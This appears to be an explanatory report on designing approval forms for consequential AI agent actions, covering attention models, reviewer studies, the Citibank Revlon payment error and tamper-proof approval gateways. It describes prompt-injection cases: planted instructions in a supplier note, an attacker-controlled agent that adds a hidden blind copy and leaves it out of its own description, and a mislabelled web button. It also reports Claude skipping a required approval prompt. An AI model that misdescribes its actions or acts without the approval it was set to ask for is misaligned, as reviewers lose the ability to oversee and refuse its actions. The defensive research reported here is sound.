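# Placing and Emphasising Critical Information on Forms Where People Approve Automated Actions

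## What an approval form asks of a reviewer, and how a displayed fact is missed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs a series of steps towards a goal. Agents can now send email, move money, edit records and delete files. To limit the damage from a wrong step, developers commonly put an approval gate in front of consequential actions, which blocks each action until a person or an automated approver allows it. The person who decides is the reviewer. The approval form is the screen, dialog or card that shows the reviewer the request, and its design affects which problems the reviewer notices.

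OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes how approval usually works. The model selects a tool, a function it can call, such as one that cancels a customer's order. If the developer has marked that tool as needing approval, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool, saves the state of the task and waits. After a person or a policy approves or rejects the call, the same task resumes. The Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting language models to outside tools, recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call and that, to prevent data leaks, applications show users the call's inputs before it runs.

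In a typical case, a user might tell an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. After several steps, the agent stops for approval. The form names the tool (send email) and lists its arguments (the values the agent will pass to the tool): the auditor's address, a subject line and an attachment, report.csv. The Approve and Refuse buttons are below the arguments. An email tool in OpenAI's documentation takes similar arguments: a recipient, a subject and a body.

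In the scenario from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a supplier's note contained planted instructions, and the agent followed them and copied raw invoice rows into the attached file. Nothing on this form looks wrong, but it omits the attachment's origin. That origin is a critical field, a fact whose value can by itself make an acceptable action unacceptable. If the planted instructions had changed the address instead, the critical field would be the recipient, which the form shows.

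Reviewers often have little besides the form to go on. Many have not watched the earlier steps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one regular AI user described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Checking the finished work later may not reveal a bad action, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code the agent delivers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully checked all or most of the agent's code, 61% still often let at least one kind of action through without looking at it closely.

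A reviewer who reads an approval prompt closely may still learn little from it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists uninformative approval prompts as a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it examines. These prompts show a command rather than its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

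Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that to intervene, a person needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it. A Refuse button provides the control, but the understanding has to come from the form's fields. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that an approver must assess each decision as an expert in the task, foresee unintended outcomes and keep track of the agent's goals, plan and prior actions. They think current interfaces do not support approvers in doing this.

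### Four stages between a fact and a refusal

A critical field can stop a bad action only if it is on the form, the reviewer looks at it and understands what its value means for that action, and that understanding changes the decision from approval to refusal.

Each stage works only with what is left from the stage before, so losses compound. The figures below are invented and show what happens to 1,000 requests that should all be refused.

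| Stage | Share that passes (invented) | Requests remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The critical field is on the form | 0.95 | 950 |
| The reviewer looks at it | 0.70 | 665 |
| The reviewer understands it | 0.80 | 532 |
| It changes the decision | 0.90 | 479 |

The product, 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90, is about 0.48, so the field stops fewer than half of the bad requests even though no single share is below 0.70. The multiplication does not assume that the stages are independent, since each share counts only the cases that passed the previous stage. With the other shares unchanged, putting the field on every form would raise the result only to 0.50, whereas getting every reviewer to look at it would raise the result to 0.68. The calculation leaves out refusals for other reasons, such as general unease about the request, so a real form could stop more bad requests than this estimate.

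Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, similarly divide a pilot's handling of an unexpected event into noticing, diagnosing and responding. Surprise can slow all three, and pilots may not notice the event at all. Across the flight-simulator experiments they pooled, pilots missed an average of 32% of unexpected events, which included obstructed runways and cockpit warning lights.

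Users of AI agents can miss displayed information at far higher rates. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with help from agents that the researchers had compromised. Only 24% of users noticed a static security disclaimer at the start. Among participants whose only warning was that disclaimer, 8.6% reported anything unusual in the agent's output, including those who answered "unsure". The share who correctly identified the attack was just 2.7%, so people who sense a problem often don't understand what it is. A general disclaimer is a weaker cue than a specific recipient or amount, so these percentages are not estimates for approval forms.

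Evidence on the last stage, deciding, is more limited. Li and colleagues describe a gap between awareness and action. Participants rated the attack in a medical task as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in that task. But people who didn't notice an attack had nothing specific to act on, so the result is arguably more about looking and understanding than deciding. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than developers who did not. This association may partly reflect heavier use of agents, but it does count against the idea that knowing about a danger is enough to make people careful.

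### Two rates for comparing forms

Researchers can compare two forms by their unsafe approval rates, meaning the fraction of requests deserving refusal that reviewers approve. This measure alone is not enough, because a form can score well by frightening reviewers into refusing safe requests too. A reviewer who refuses everything has an unsafe approval rate of zero but prevents the agent from doing any work.

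For this reason Hossain and colleagues pair it with the legitimate approval rate, which is the share of acceptable requests that were approved. A reviewer who refuses everything also scores zero on this second rate, which exposes the failure. They assigned 80 volunteers to four interfaces, 20 to each, and each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which should have been refused.

| Interface | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate |
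|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Description plus exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Arguments, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Both rates decrease from each row of the table to the next. Reviewers made 27 fewer unsafe approvals out of 120 with the third interface than with the first, and 5 fewer legitimate approvals out of 120. Because the groups are small, the differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain, and the difference between the last two rows is compatible with no effect.

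Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common bad requests are. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 requests should be refused and that the same rates held. Changing from the first interface to the third would then stop two or three more bad actions and block about 41 more good ones. That may be worthwhile for large payments but probably isn't for routine file edits. The rates would be unlikely to hold, however, because habituation weakens attention to a prompt that keeps reappearing. A single accuracy score doesn't show this trade-off, since a reviewer who approves everything would be right 99% of the time with 10 bad requests in 1,000. Signal-detection calculations, which separate the ability to tell good requests from bad ones from a general tendency to refuse, need the refusal rates for both good and bad requests.

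People can also bypass an approval step that takes too much effort. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 80 of its 290 reports to automatic approval, in which users let all actions run without prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

### Where reviewers look: the SEEV model

Of the four stages, looking is the one for which human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has the most developed theory. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues built a model called SEEV, for salience, effort, expectancy and value, to predict where people direct their eyes in settings such as cockpits. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give its additive form:

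P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(AOI) is the probability that a person attends to an area of interest, here one field on the form. Capital letters stand for properties of the display or setting, and small letters are weights for how strongly each property affects attention. The probability rises with salience, expectancy and value, and falls with effort.

Salience (S) is how strongly something draws the eye, whether or not it matters. Gore and colleagues rate the salience of a display change from 1 (no increase in brightness) to 4 (repeated flashing). On a static form, salience comes mainly from contrast, size and colour.

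Effort (EF) is the work of getting to the information. In Gore and colleagues' software, it grows with the angle between the current point of gaze and the next one, up to 90 degrees. Fields on one screen are only a few degrees apart, so on an approval form the effort that matters is more likely to come from scrolling, opening a collapsed panel or switching to another window. Counting these actions as effort is a natural extension of the term.

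Expectancy (EX) reflects how often new information has appeared at a location. Pilots seldom check an instrument whose reading changes at a constant rate. Likewise, a reviewer has little reason to read the recipient line on the 201st request if it has shown the same address for the previous 200.

Value (V) is the importance of the information, or how much harm missing it would do. Gore and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the importance of each task by an area's relevance to that task and adding the results. In their example, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading 0.2. The front window scores (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.50, and the navigation display only 0.08. By the same calculation, a reviewer who mainly wants the report sent, and only secondarily wants to protect the raw data, will place a low value on where the attachment came from.

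An invented example shows how the terms trade off. Set every weight to 1 and score each term from 0 to 1. A prominent summary written by the agent might score 0.6 for salience, 0.1 for effort, 0.7 for expectancy and 0.3 for value, a total of 1.5. The attachment's origin, hidden behind a "details" link, might score 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9, a total of 0.6. The origin is three times as valuable and still loses. Moving it onto the face of the form, which cuts its effort to 0.1, raises its total to 1.1. (As these totals show, the raw sum can exceed 1, so it is better read as a score for ranking fields than as a literal probability.)

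*Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review of research on driving, gives a version of the formula that multiplies expectancy by value instead of adding them. Under multiplication, if the content of a field on an approval form never changes and expectancy falls to zero, the field's value attracts no attention, whereas it would attract some under addition. Only salience can still draw the eye to a field that has been harmless every time so far.

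Wickens and colleagues report that SEEV accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how long pilots looked at different areas in a set of light-aircraft studies. An extended version, which added an event for the pilot to notice, predicted miss rates that correlated at 0.73 with observed rates across six conditions. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested two of SEEV's terms by having 33 students watch six dials for pointers that crossed a threshold. In half of the trials, the students could see only the area around their point of gaze, and they matched their attention to the dials' speeds much less well. This suggests that visible movement had been guiding them along with learned expectation.

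SEEV is a design model, and its predictions can be wrong. The driving review describes an experiment with identical road signs on both sides of the road. SEEV predicted that drivers would favour the right-hand signs, which took less effort to see, but they preferred the left. The model also predicts total looking time, not how gaze moves from moment to moment. Its tests involved cockpits, roads and dials, which people monitor continuously, whereas a reviewer may look at an approval form for only a few seconds. *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* (Steelman, McCarley and colleagues, 2017) suggests using such models to narrow the range of layouts that a designer has to consider.

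### Noticing a field and judging it correctly

Salience and value are separate terms in the formula, and on a badly designed form the most salient item is not the most valuable one. The driving review reports that billboards attract more attention than any other roadside object, though they are irrelevant to driving, while drivers in one study noticed only one traffic sign in four. A large logo or a brightly coloured Approve button can similarly draw a reviewer's attention away from the information that matters. Making the right field more salient helps, but Steelman, McCarley and Wickens caution in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that salience alone does not guarantee that people will notice an alert, because the task and the surrounding display also affect how noticeable it is.

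A reviewer who notices the field may still misjudge it. More insight into the agent can help. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments and found that such insight had a promising effect on understanding and performance when people responded to an agent's proposals, although results varied with the task and the display.

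People who actively check can still miss defects, however. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 participants complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect which the automatic checks did not catch. Participants resolved 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some had run only generic checks, and others had produced evidence of the defect but misread it. General eye-tracking measures did not reliably distinguish the defects a person resolved from those the same person missed.

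## Choosing the facts the reviewer must be shown

Many approval forms get their fields by default. In Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building agents, the built-in confirmation step gives the application a function name and its parameter values to show the user, according to the Amazon Web Services guidance page *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. The software needs those values to run the action, but a person may need other information to judge it. In the invoice example, the email tool needed only the attachment's file name, while the reviewer needed to know where the attachment's rows came from.

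A designer can instead work backwards from the harms. The procedure below follows from the definition of a critical field but has not been tested. It can help designers find candidate fields, but it does not guarantee that reviewers will notice them.

### From harms to critical fields

The designer first lists the harms that the approval gate exists to stop, in concrete terms such as "customer records reach someone outside the company" rather than "privacy risk". For each harm, the designer writes one request that a reviewer should approve and one that they should refuse, identical except for a single fact. That fact is a critical field, because if the form omits it, even a careful reviewer cannot tell the two requests apart.

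Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder of old project files. The request is acceptable if the folder has a current backup, but not otherwise. The command is the same in both cases, so a form that shows only the command omits the critical fact, which is whether a backup exists.

Telling a harmful request from a harmless one sometimes depends on a comparison. Most reviewers learn little from a bank account number alone, but a great deal from being told that it differs from the one used for the last forty payments. If the form shows only the new number, the reviewer has to make that comparison from memory. In other cases, no single fact distinguishes the two requests, because each step is acceptable alone and only the combination does damage. The form then needs a sentence describing the combined effect, because another field would not convey it.

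The test also identifies fields to leave out. If the designer cannot write a pair in which a fact, such as the request's internal ID number, changes the correct decision, there is no safety reason to put that fact on the form. But the test finds fields only for harms on the list, so the list should draw on past incidents and near misses as well as imagination.

In one such incident, in August 2020, Citibank meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company whose loan it administered. According to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022), the bank instead paid off the $894 million loan, which was not due until 2023.

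The trial court's 2021 opinion, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, describes how three people let the mistaken payment through. The easiest way to pay the interest in Citibank's loan software was to enter the transaction as if the borrower were repaying the whole loan, and then divert the principal to an internal account. Diverting it required setting three fields, labelled principal, front and fund, but staff set only the principal field. The person who entered the payment, the person who checked it and the manager who gave final approval all believed that this was enough. The manager even noted in the approval that the principal was going to the internal account. The software warned that funds would leave the bank but did not show the amount.

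The critical field is the total leaving the bank, because that is where the intended payment and the mistaken one differ. The three reviewers had to infer the total from the settings, and all made the same wrong inference. A fourth reviewer with the same screen might not have helped much. If the screen had shown the total, each reviewer would have seen a figure more than a hundred times too large, and software could also have compared the total with the interest due.

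The case also shows the risk of calling payments reversible. According to Choate's legal summary, *Federal Appeals Court Rules Citibank Entitled to Recover $500M Erroneous Payment*, lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others kept more than $500 million. A district court sided with the lenders who kept the money in February 2021, and an appeals court did not vacate that ruling until September 2022.

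### Why commands are poor evidence of effects

Coding agents often ask for approval of a shell command, a line of text that tells the computer to run a program. As with Citibank's settings, the reviewer must infer the result from the input. This inference is unreliable because a command's effect depends on the code it starts and the files already present. A reviewer or filter that watches for one command will also miss others that do the same thing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists several ways to delete a file, including three shell commands and a Python function.

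Researchers in that study collected 290 public reports between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm, so the 31 reports of uninformative approval prompts cannot be counted as 31 accidents. They show that the problem recurs, but not how often prompts in general are uninformative, because people chose which problems to report. User review contributed to 105 reports, six of which involve both uninformative prompts and automatic approval.

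In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched it for the result. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about the editing command. It could have shown the effect on one line, with the file's path, the old word and the new one.

The same researchers built YoloFS, a file system that has users review the effects of commands rather than the commands themselves. It holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, and it prompts the user when a program tries to open a sensitive file. Suppose an agent builds a project that contains a malicious component. A prompt to approve the command would show a routine build command. With YoloFS, the user would instead decide whether to allow a read of their SSH key, a file that grants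 access to other computers. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS detected and undid the damage in 8. These agents were checking their own work, so the result does not measure how well people would do with the same information.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further with Caper, a system that runs each command before it is approved. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs the command in an isolated container with no network access, recording what it does and withholding its output from the agent. It then condenses the recording into a short report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, reads of protected files such as stored passwords, and the command's output. A language model, not a person, reads the report alongside the user's task and allows or blocks the command. If the command is allowed, Caper keeps the changes;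 otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The experiment behind Caper is similar to the one-fact-difference test. The researchers wrote 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. They paired each with a safe twin that has the same request and command but harmless code inside the tool, so the command doesn't reveal which one is dangerous. The table shows how the same language model performed when given different information.

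| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation, including the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

When the approver wasn't shown a command's effects, it could reduce harm only by becoming suspicious of everything, and it blocked more than half of the harmless commands. Showing it effects predicted from the command and the files it mentions reduced the harm, but the approver remained suspicious of harmless commands. Showing it the observed effects let it prevent more harm while approving more commands. In one task, a database migration also deleted three tables. The report of the command's effects showed the database shrinking from 32 to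 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command on that basis without seeing the code responsible.

A person reading the same report might do better or worse. A weaker language model misjudged many cases even when it had the observed effects. With them, it blocked far fewer safe twins (4.9%, down from 53.9%) but let more dangerous tasks end in harm (33.3%, up from 25.5%).

Running an action in advance also has limits. Caper can roll back changes inside its container, but nobody can send a real email or bank transfer as a test and then take it back. Code may also behave differently on a second run, or detect a test environment and wait. For payments and messages, the software has to calculate the effect instead, for example by adding up what will leave each account or listing everyone who will receive a file.

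### What practitioners say they check

Reviewers already have views about which facts matter. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose several reasons for taking extra care. The most common was the type of action, with 76.6% saying they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. Most (63.6%) also said they check unexpected requests more carefully, and 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects.

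Their willingness to approve showed a similar pattern. Nearly all (98.1%) were more likely to grant read-only access, and 81.3% were more likely to grant access with clear bounds. But 69.2% were less likely to allow deletion, and 67.3% were less likely to allow a request that did not fit the task. A majority (61.7%) would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never grant administrator rights.

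These answers suggest a starting list for a coding agent's form: whether the action reads, changes or deletes something, how far its effects reach, how it relates to what the user asked for, and whether anyone can undo it. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend making reversibility clearer and separating what an agent is permitted to do from what the user intended. Existing prompts leave users to infer much of this. When respondents described which parts of a request they focus on, 31.8% said the named file and 25.2% said the command or title.

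The list needs checking against the one-fact-difference test, because the cues that make people careful may not separate good requests from bad ones. The setup.py request looked routine and expected, but it could still run anything. One interviewee said they had approved an action expecting one thing and the agent did another. The survey also relies on self-reports, so the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully may be less careful than they think. Its respondents were recruited partly through personal contacts and social media.

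### Rule, visible field or detail on demand

The designer can assign each fact, even a critical one, to an automatic rule, to the part of the form that is always visible, or to detail that the reviewer opens when needed. The choice depends on whether a machine can settle the matter, how severe the harm would be and how easily someone could reverse it.

If software can decide reliably from the fact alone, a rule should handle it. For example, an agent that must never email outside the company needs a hard block on outside addresses, because asking a reviewer to spot them only adds a chance of error. If the decision needs judgement, the fact belongs on the visible part of the form when a mistake would be severe or hard to undo, and can go into the detail when a mistake would be minor and easy to reverse. Supporting evidence, such as the document behind a displayed figure, can also go into the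 detail.

Severity should usually take priority over reversibility. Hiding a fact can be unsafe even when someone could in principle undo the action. In the YoloFS study, only 31% of the harmful cases with a known outcome were easy to recover from, while 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved permanent loss.

AWS recommends a similar division by risk. Agents can read data without approval, one reviewer approves low-risk writes, and financial transactions, deletions and outside messages get stricter approval. AWS also advises against letting a language model classify the risk if it has processed the same untrusted content as the request, since planted text could cause it to label a dangerous action harmless. It recommends that fixed rules determine the final classification. This is vendor guidance without test results, but the point about planted text applies to any rule that relies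 on a model's reading.

Rules are harder to write when the right answer depends on the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would obstruct someone who uses a specialist travel agency, and it would allow sharing for someone who never wants to share a passport. The paper reviews 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions. Twelve reduced the effort of writing rules, eleven expressed rules in a precise formal language, and twelve enforced them without relying on AI or on its judgement at the moment of action, but none did all three.

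The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner examined mostly offered a choice between frequent approval prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could barely control. In the Claude chatbot, a permission set to "Needs approval" did not always produce a prompt: Claude created an email draft without asking, and said that it had inferred permission from the user's request. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions. Michael and Roesner classify systems by how users set rules and how software enforces them, not by which facts appear on a prompt, so their survey offers little evidence on whether the prompts that appeared were informative. It does show that designers can't assume a field protects anyone until they have checked that the form appears.

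Users may not want to write the rules, either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. Those rules blocked less overreach than asking people to approve each action or leaving decisions to an automated reviewer, largely because participants set most of the rules to "ask" and then approved the harmful actions when asked. Assigning a fact to a rule therefore helps only if the rule allows or blocks the action without asking the user.

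### Facts that the law requires

When a bank asks a customer to authenticate a remote electronic payment, European law requires it to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. This requirement, known as dynamic linking, is in Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389. The authentication code must be specific to both the amount and the payee, and a change to either invalidates it. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the listed payees.

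The payee and the amount both pass the one-fact-difference test for almost any payment, because changing either one alone can turn a good payment into a bad one. But the law sets only a minimum, and a form that shows just these two facts can leave the reviewer unaware of other dangers. For example, Article 5 doesn't require the bank to mention that a supplier's account number changed last week. The regulation also allows an exemption for dedicated corporate payment systems that regulators consider secure enough, so the rule may not cover a company's internal approval form.

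The European Union's AI Act lists what human overseers must be able to do but doesn't specify which fields a form must display. According to *Article 14*, the European Commission's official page with the current text, a high-risk AI system must enable the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it. A company would therefore have to work out for itself which facts its reviewers need to interpret a particular output.

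Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates generally must comply only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Annex III does not list paying a supplier's invoice, so many payment agents will not have to meet Article 14.

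### A supplier payment to a changed account

To illustrate the procedure, suppose an agent that prepares payments for a small manufacturer requests approval to pay €18,400 to Harrow Paper, a supplier for six years. The money would go to a bank account that replaced the supplier's old one three days ago. The change may be genuine, or it may be a common fraud in which someone impersonating a supplier emails new bank details and the customer pays the next real invoice to the thief.

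The manufacturer wants the gate to stop five things: paying an impostor, paying the wrong amount, paying an invoice twice, paying for goods that never arrived and paying earlier than necessary.

For the impostor, the designer might first write two otherwise identical payment requests, one to the account Harrow Paper has always used and one to a new account that nobody has confirmed. This pair makes the change of account the critical field, but suppliers do change banks, and a form that flags every change would treat honest and fraudulent ones alike. To separate them, the designer can write a second pair in which both accounts are new and an employee has telephoned to confirm each one. In the acceptable request, the employee called a number the company has had on file since 2020. In the other, the employee called the number in the email that announced the change, and so probably spoke to the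 thief. The critical field is therefore the source of the telephone number.

If an invoice is for €18,400 but the payment is for €184,000, software can compare the two figures and block the payment. The form should still show the amount, because a forged or inflated invoice will match its own payment, and the reviewer may know that the company never orders that much paper.

Software can check for duplicate invoices and missing deliveries by searching records. Early payment costs the company little, and staff can cancel a scheduled transfer before its date.

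| Fact | Assignment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Always visible | A wrong recipient is a severe harm |
| Amount and currency | Always visible | The reviewer may recognise an implausible total |
| Destination account, with the date it changed | Always visible | A change is a warning sign but may be genuine |
| Who confirmed the change, when, and where the telephone number came from | Always visible | Judging the confirmation takes some knowledge of the people involved |
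| No confirmation on record | Automatic rule: block | Software can tell that the record is missing |
| Payment differs from invoice or order | Automatic rule: block | Software can compare the figures |
| Invoice already paid | Automatic rule: block | Software can search past payments |
| No delivery on record | Automatic rule: block | Software can search delivery records |
| Due date | Detail on demand | An early payment is a minor harm and easy to cancel |
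| Invoice and the email announcing the change | Detail on demand | They support the visible fields |

The visible part of the form has four fields. The designer leaves out the tool's name, the agent's software version, the request ID and the supplier's postal address, because none of them distinguishes a good payment from a bad one here. The designer also leaves out the agent's explanation of why the new account is legitimate, because the agent may be repeating the fraudulent email. AWS lists a missing reasoning chain as a common failure of approval forms, so a designer following its advice would keep the explanation in the form's details, where an investigator can find it.

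The rules are reliable only if the records they use are accurate. If the thief had already persuaded someone to replace the telephone number on file, the confirmation would look sound unless the form showed how long the company had held that number. Blocks also need a way to handle exceptions, such as a deposit paid before delivery, or staff will start entering false delivery records to get suppliers paid.

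### The cost of another field

Adding information can help, and in the four-interface experiment unsafe approvals fell with each addition. But this doesn't justify putting everything on the form, because a reviewer with only a few seconds looks at some fields and skips others, and each new field draws attention away from the rest.

A rough calculation shows when an addition is worthwhile. Assume that each bad request has one field that gives it away, and that the reviewer looks at any given field with probability *q*. A new field would expose a share *p* of bad requests that the form currently hides, but the extra clutter lowers the probability of looking at each field to *q′*. The reviewer now looks at the decisive field in *q′* of bad requests, compared with (1 − *p*)·*q* before. The addition helps only if

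*p* > 1 − *q′*/*q*

Suppose that adding a field lowers the probability that the reviewer sees the decisive field from 0.70 to 0.65. The new field is then worth adding only if it is the decisive one in more than about 7% of bad requests. If it is decisive in 3%, adding it lowers the number of bad requests in which the reviewer sees the decisive field from 679 to 650 in every 1,000. If it is decisive in 15%, adding it raises the number from 595 to 650. These figures are invented, and a good layout could keep the most important fields easy to see despite the addition. Where losses differ in size, the designer should count money or damage instead of requests. A changed bank account may be rare among bad payments and still be worth showing, because the company could lose the entire sum.

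Caper offers a partial comparison. Its reports had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes on one benchmark, against 62.5 for the raw recordings, so most of the recorded activity never reached the approver. But harmful outcomes on the twin tasks rose from 7.8% to 13.7% when the researchers removed the lines showing what had changed inside each file. Adding the full conversation to the command and its observed effects did not help on those tasks, and the approver did best without it. But the hidden damage in those tasks was wrong whatever the user had said. In the invoice example, the raw rows are a problem because the user said to send only summary totals, so a form that omitted this instruction to save space would hide the reason to refuse.

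## Making the form describe the action that will run

A form can show every critical field and still mislead the reviewer if the values are false. The agent requesting approval often writes the text the reviewer reads. This agent narration may be wrong because the agent has misinterpreted its own action, or because someone planted instructions in a document it read. Printing a false recipient in larger type makes the reviewer more likely to read the wrong name but does not correct it. The alternative is trusted rendering, in which software that the agent cannot alter produces the text from the action itself.

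Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, used a single email to compare an agent's own description of an action with a form that software builds from the call itself. A user asks an agent to send a report to their boss. The agent, which an attacker controls, adds a blind copy to another address and describes everything except the copy, so a reviewer who sees only that description has nothing to object to. The form built from the call shows both addresses in its title. The researchers gave each version to 15 language models acting as automated approvers. All 15 approved the agent's description and refused the version built from the call.

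One proposal sets two conditions for an approval to protect anything. A compromised agent must not be able to produce the approval itself, and the approval must be tied to the exact action that runs. Typing "yes" in the agent's own chat fails the first condition because the agent controls that channel. A one-time code fails the second because it isn't tied to any particular action.

### From tool call to execution

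To test these conditions, Kodathala and colleagues built Agent Step-Up (ASU), a gateway that runs on a separate computer and handles every consequential call. For an email to an outside auditor, it would work as follows:

1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call with a recipient, a subject and an attachment. It may add an explanation, which the gateway keeps separate.
2. The gateway converts the call into a structured description, the descriptor. This records the tool, the kind of effect (such as send, pay or delete), each argument with its type, and every recipient, account, web address and file path involved. The gateway puts values into a standard form, for example by expanding a shortened file path, and refuses arguments it does not recognise.
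3. Fixed rules allow the action, deny it or require approval. If it needs approval, the gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. The user opens a page on their phone, which shows a card that the gateway has drawn from the descriptor.
5. If the user approves, the phone signs a code derived from the descriptor, using a passkey (a secret key that the agent cannot reach). The gateway checks the signature.
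6. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored descriptor. If the agent sends different arguments this time, nothing runs.

The signed code ties the approval to the action. In simplified notation:

h = H(Δ)

c = H(tag, h, id, n, g)

Here Δ is the descriptor and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short digest that in practice no other text shares. The phone signs c, which combines a version label (tag), the action's digest (h), the request's reference number (id), a random number used once (n) and the digest of any standing permission the user grants (g). Changing one character of the recipient changes h and therefore c, so the old signature is no longer valid.

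Without this link, a form can be accurate when the reviewer reads it and wrong by the time the action runs. Kodathala and colleagues checked for this problem in common agent frameworks. Of the eight approval mechanisms they could measure, three ran only what the reviewer had approved and one gave partial protection. The other four let another program or person change the arguments between approval and execution. OpenAI's framework was among the first three because it rejects a resumed task whose arguments have changed. Scripted attacks that swapped the arguments or reused an old approval always succeeded when the approval covered only a session, and never succeeded against ASU.

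A binding covers only what is in the descriptor. If the descriptor holds an attachment's file name but not its contents, the file could change after approval. A designer can close this gap by adding a digest of the file's contents.

The researchers also used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove that ASU runs an action only if the user has approved either that action or a permission that covers it. The proof assumes that the reviewer decides from the card's trusted fields rather than the agent's explanation, that only the user can register the approving phone, and that the page shows the same action the phone signs. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

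With a standing permission, one approval covers more than one action. ASU's "allow similar" option fixes the recipients, accounts and file paths, and lets only the amount, up to a cap, and some free text vary. In one simulated attack, an agent tried to use such a permission to reach a new recipient. The option cut the attack's success rate from 0.20 to zero when the approver read the card imperfectly. When the approver sometimes approved without reading, the rate rose from 0.30 to 0.70, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

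### When the action is a click on a web page

Agents that operate a browser often have no list of arguments to display, because they act by clicking buttons whose labels were chosen by the page's owner. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) describe a user who wants to save a bank transfer as a draft, on a page where the "Save draft" button sends 5,000 to a stranger. If the confirmation repeated the button's label, the user would see a request to approve saving a draft.

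Their software instead reads the form that the button would submit and extracts the type of action, the destination, the recipient and the amount. It displays these on a card in the browser's own interface, where the page cannot restyle or cover them, and makes Deny the default. The card also shows whether the recipient and amount came from the user's instruction or from the page. Just before the browser sends the request, the software checks the recipient and amount again and stops if either has changed.

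Irshad and colleagues tested this on 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks, with five language models driving the browser.

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

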